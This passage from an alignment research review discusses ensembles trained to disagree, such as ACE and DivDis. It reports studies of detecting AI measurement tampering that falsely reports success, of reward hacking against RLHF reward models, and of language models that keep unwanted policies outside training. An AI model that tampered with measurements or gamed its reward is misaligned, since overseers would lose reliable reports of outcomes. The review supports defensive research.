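Armstrong argues that unlabelled data help to show which extrapolations matter. Suppose every source image has either a 0 above another 0 or a 1 above another 1. People see two features, the upper and the lower digit, but each curve of each digit also predicts the label. If the new images pair a 0 with a 1, the useful extrapolations to compare are labelling by the upper digit and labelling by the lower one. If they instead join the left half of one digit to the right half of another, it becomes more useful to compare labelling by the left half with labelling by the right.

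Filan mainly objects that too many features are always changing. For example, the Bitcoin blockchain, a growing public record of transactions, reaches a new record length almost every day. A system could extend "a high bank balance is good" in the normal way, or reverse it once the blockchain reaches a certain length. Both rules fit all past data. Armstrong agrees that splintering happens constantly but replies that few possible extrapolations are reasonable, and suggests combining the candidates conservatively.

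Filan points out that this fails if the candidates are opposites. If one assigns a situation the value x and the other assigns it −x, their average is zero and the system has no preference. The prudent CoinRun agent avoided this problem because it could satisfy both of its goals, getting the coin and reaching the right-hand end. Armstrong accepts that strictly opposed values do not combine well and calls conservative combination a placeholder. A further reply is that a sudden reversal should be ignored unless people's behaviour or stated preferences point to it, just as scientists do not expect a law of nature to reverse tomorrow for no reason.

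That rule is sensible, but it is a prior assumption about human values, and Filan presses Armstrong on how to program it. Armstrong suggests scoring extrapolations by how simple they are, whether they avoid unexplained reversals, and how well they fit what people want their own values to be like. ACE's loss includes none of these criteria. If ACE avoids reversed rules, it must be because other rules are easier for the network to learn.

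Armstrong also describes human choice among the candidate extrapolations as a stopgap for current systems. The harder task, in Armstrong's view, is getting the right extrapolation onto the list. If a system is undecided between making people happy and making videos of happy people, the right goal is already among its candidates and most of the work is done. No theory guarantees that this will succeed, and Armstrong considers it largely a question for experiments.

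### Real and falsely reported success

Measurement tampering is a problem closer to the supervision of advanced AI. When people cannot observe an outcome directly, they have to rely on measurements, which an AI system might tamper with. In 2025, Daniels and colleagues tested ACE and DivDis on two datasets from a benchmark for detecting such tampering, where the task is to distinguish outcomes that are actually good from those falsely reported as good.

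The source data are trusted examples, on which the measurements are always accurate. A classifier that detects good outcomes and one that detects good measurements therefore fit them equally well. The target data are harder examples that may involve tampering:

| Real outcome | Measurements | Does it occur? | Outcome classifier | Measurement classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | Yes | "good" | "good" |
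| Bad | Bad | Yes | "bad" | "bad" |
| Bad | Good | Yes, after tampering | "bad" | "good" |
| Good | Bad | No | – | – |

The system in the benchmark never tampers when the outcome is good, so the last row does not occur. Conflicting examples are all of one kind, unlike in the animal photos. Daniels and colleagues used this to choose a hypothesis without target labels. They trained the first head to predict "bad" and the second "good" wherever the heads disagreed. If the disagreement is about tampering, the first head must be the outcome classifier.

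The same structure puts DivDis at a disadvantage. Its loss favours heads whose predictions are independent, but here a good outcome guarantees good measurements. The right pair of classifiers is therefore never independent on a target set that contains both good outcomes and bad measurements, whatever the share of tampering. This may help explain why DivDis did worse than ACE, although Daniels and colleagues do not suggest this.

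The comparison included two simple baselines, a classifier trained only on the trusted examples and a model that predicted whether all the measurements would be good. The strongest method was a probe trained to tell trusted examples from untrusted ones whose measurements contradict one another. Such contradictions can reveal an incomplete attempt at tampering.

Averaged over eight random seeds, the probe had an AUC of 0.985 on the first dataset and 0.961 on the second. ACE scored below the probe on both datasets, but it came within one point on the first and clearly beat both baselines on the second. DivDis also beat the baselines on both datasets, but by less than ACE did.

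ACE and DivDis treated the untrusted examples as unlabelled and ignored their measurements, which the probe needs. The two methods could therefore still be useful if a system tampered well enough to leave no contradictory measurements. The benchmark did not include such a system, so this possibility is worth testing.

The data also suited ACE, because falsely reported successes made up about 10% of the untrusted examples and Daniels and colleagues used ACE with a bound of 0.1. But the test was difficult because every untrusted example was harder than the trusted ones. Heads could have learned to disagree about hard examples in general, and the rule for choosing a head would then have picked the more pessimistic one, which would not have been a tampering detector. The experiments used language models with 350 million and one billion parameters, which are very small by current standards.

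### Disagreement between reward models

Alignment researchers have used ordinary ensembles more widely than ensembles trained to disagree. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model learns from people's judgements to score a language model's answers, and the language model then learns to produce answers that score highly. Some of those answers score highly only because the reward model is wrong about them, a problem called reward hacking.

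*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) lists work from 2023 by Coste and colleagues and by Eisenstein and colleagues among the first attempts to reduce the problem with ensembles. Several reward models score each answer, and the language model receives less reward when they disagree. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the main rules for combining the scores are limits or approximations of one formula. For M reward models with scores r_1, …, r_M, it becomes

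r̃ = −β log [ (1/M) Σ_m exp(−r_m / β) ]

where β > 0 controls the caution. As β grows, r̃ approaches the average score. As β approaches zero, it approaches the lowest score. In between, it is roughly the average minus the variance divided by 2β, which is a direct penalty for disagreement.

The table applies these rules to three invented answers, with β = 2 in the last column.

| Answer | Three models' scores | Average | Lowest | r̃ |
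|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound answer | 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Bad answer that misleads two models | 9, 8, 1 | 6 | 1 | 3.1 |
| Bad answer that misleads all three | 9, 9, 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Averaging alone would favour the second answer over the sound one. Both cautious rules correct that mistake, but no rule in the table lowers the reward for the third answer, because the models share the error and there is no disagreement to penalise. Models trained in the same way on the same human judgements are especially likely to share errors, such as a preference for long or confident answers. Eisenstein and colleagues state their overall conclusion in their paper's subtitle, *Reward Model Ensembles Mitigate but do not Eliminate Reward Hacking*.

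The problem resembles the background shortcut in deep ensembles, but optimisation makes it worse. A photo of a cow on sand turns up by chance, whereas the language model is trained to find high-scoring answers. If the ensemble penalises every error except those its members share, training will tend to move the language model towards the shared errors.

Limited computation also restricts how different the reward models can be. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews earlier work by two groups. One saved computation by having several small output heads share a network. The other compared such heads with ensembles whose members each had their own small set of adjustments to the network's internal weights. These ensembles were more effective against reward hacking, perhaps because their members could represent an answer differently as well as score it differently.

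Training reward models to disagree about unlabelled answers might expose some errors they share. It could also make them contradict one another for no good reason, and a cautious rule would then penalise good answers too.

### How far the evidence on language models reaches

Language models can also act on different goals in training and in other conditions. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) describes one way this could happen. If a model behaves like a mixture of policies for different conditions, training may change which policy it follows without changing the policies themselves. The model then behaves better in training but keeps an unwanted policy for other conditions. The demonstrations are deliberately artificial, so they show that such failures are possible, not that they are common.

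*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava et al., 2026) tested whether ensembles help when a false clue is more prominent in a model than the truth. The paper studied methods for getting correct answers from a language model without correct labels for the task. Such methods would be necessary for tasks too hard for people to check. Most of them train a probe on the model's internal representation.

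In one test, Llama 3.1 8B had to identify which of two solutions to a maths problem was correct, and the prompt said that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation in one solution usually changed accuracy by less than five points, and a different grammatical tense by less than two. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the more prominent a feature is in the model, the more likely a probe is to find it instead of the truth.

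They then combined 128 or 256 probes. In one version, each new probe labelled the training examples. It got a weight of +1 if it agreed with the existing ensemble on more than half of them, and −1 otherwise. This keeps probes from cancelling one another out, but it treats disagreement as a sign that a probe's labels are reversed. Another version gave more weight to probes that did well on an easier task with known answers.

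The ensembles helped in some cases, but no method was reliable across all the tests. When the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct, nearly every method's predictions matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. Only ensembles built from the main directions of variation in the model's representation avoided this. When the prompt asked about sexual content in online comments, the ensembles still tended to detect toxicity instead.

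Canavan and colleagues did not train probes to disagree, but their political statements would be a natural place to try it. Accuracy and political leaning are uncorrelated in those statements, which suits DivDis when the labels are balanced.

A related approach has a weaker model (the teacher) label examples for a stronger one (the student), as a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. Daniels and colleagues name this as a future use for ACE. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, analyse when the student improves on the teacher. In their theory, it always does if it has enough examples and the share of conflicting examples is the same in the teacher's labelled data and the student's unlabelled data. If the shares differ, the gain tends to shrink with the square of the difference and can disappear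 even with unlimited data. Their remedy is to retrain the student on the examples it is most confident about. This does not use disagreement, and the spurious-correlation benchmarks they name, including Waterbirds, consist of images.

Choosing models that differ from one another can help without any new training. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared ensembles selected for diversity with others of similar ability, using majority votes on ten benchmarks. The diverse ensembles gave fewer wrong answers on all ten and more correct answers on nine. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, wrong answers fell from 9.3 to 7.3 per 100. On Humanity's Last Exam, they fell from 47.0 to 42.7, but much of that benefit came from abstaining, as 5.5 more questions per 100 went unanswered and correct answers fell slightly. These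 were ordinary test questions, so the result does not show whether diverse models would disagree about an input on which a proxy and an intended goal conflict.

The most direct test of trained diversity in language modelling had a negative result. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) first trained image networks one after another, penalising each for representing images the same way as an earlier one. After training on ImageNet, their combined features gave 35.7% accuracy on new image classes, compared with 29.8% for networks that differed only in their random starts.

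Yunis then trained small language models on simple stories and tested ensembles of them on Simple English Wikipedia. The table shows the average loss in predicting the next piece of text, where lower is better.

| What made the models differ | Loss on Wikipedia |
|---|---|
| Random starts only | 7.68 ± 0.02 |
| Penalty for similar internal representations | 7.69 ± 0.03 |
| Reward for different predictions | 7.69 ± 0.02 |
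| Reward for different probabilities of the correct text only | 7.66 ± 0.02 |
| Extra weight on an earlier model's errors | 7.66 ± 0.01 |

None of the methods clearly beat random starts. The penalty made the models' internal representations less similar, but their predictions remained much the same, so the models had satisfied the penalty without learning a different way to predict text. Rewarding different predictions avoids this problem, but it also rewards a model for disagreeing with an earlier one that is right.

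DivDis, D-BAT and ACE might do better because they train models to disagree on unlabelled target data. Yunis used no target text in training because developers may not know in advance what a model will face. The test also measured average prediction loss on a new kind of text, where a model could stop using a spurious feature without changing the loss much.
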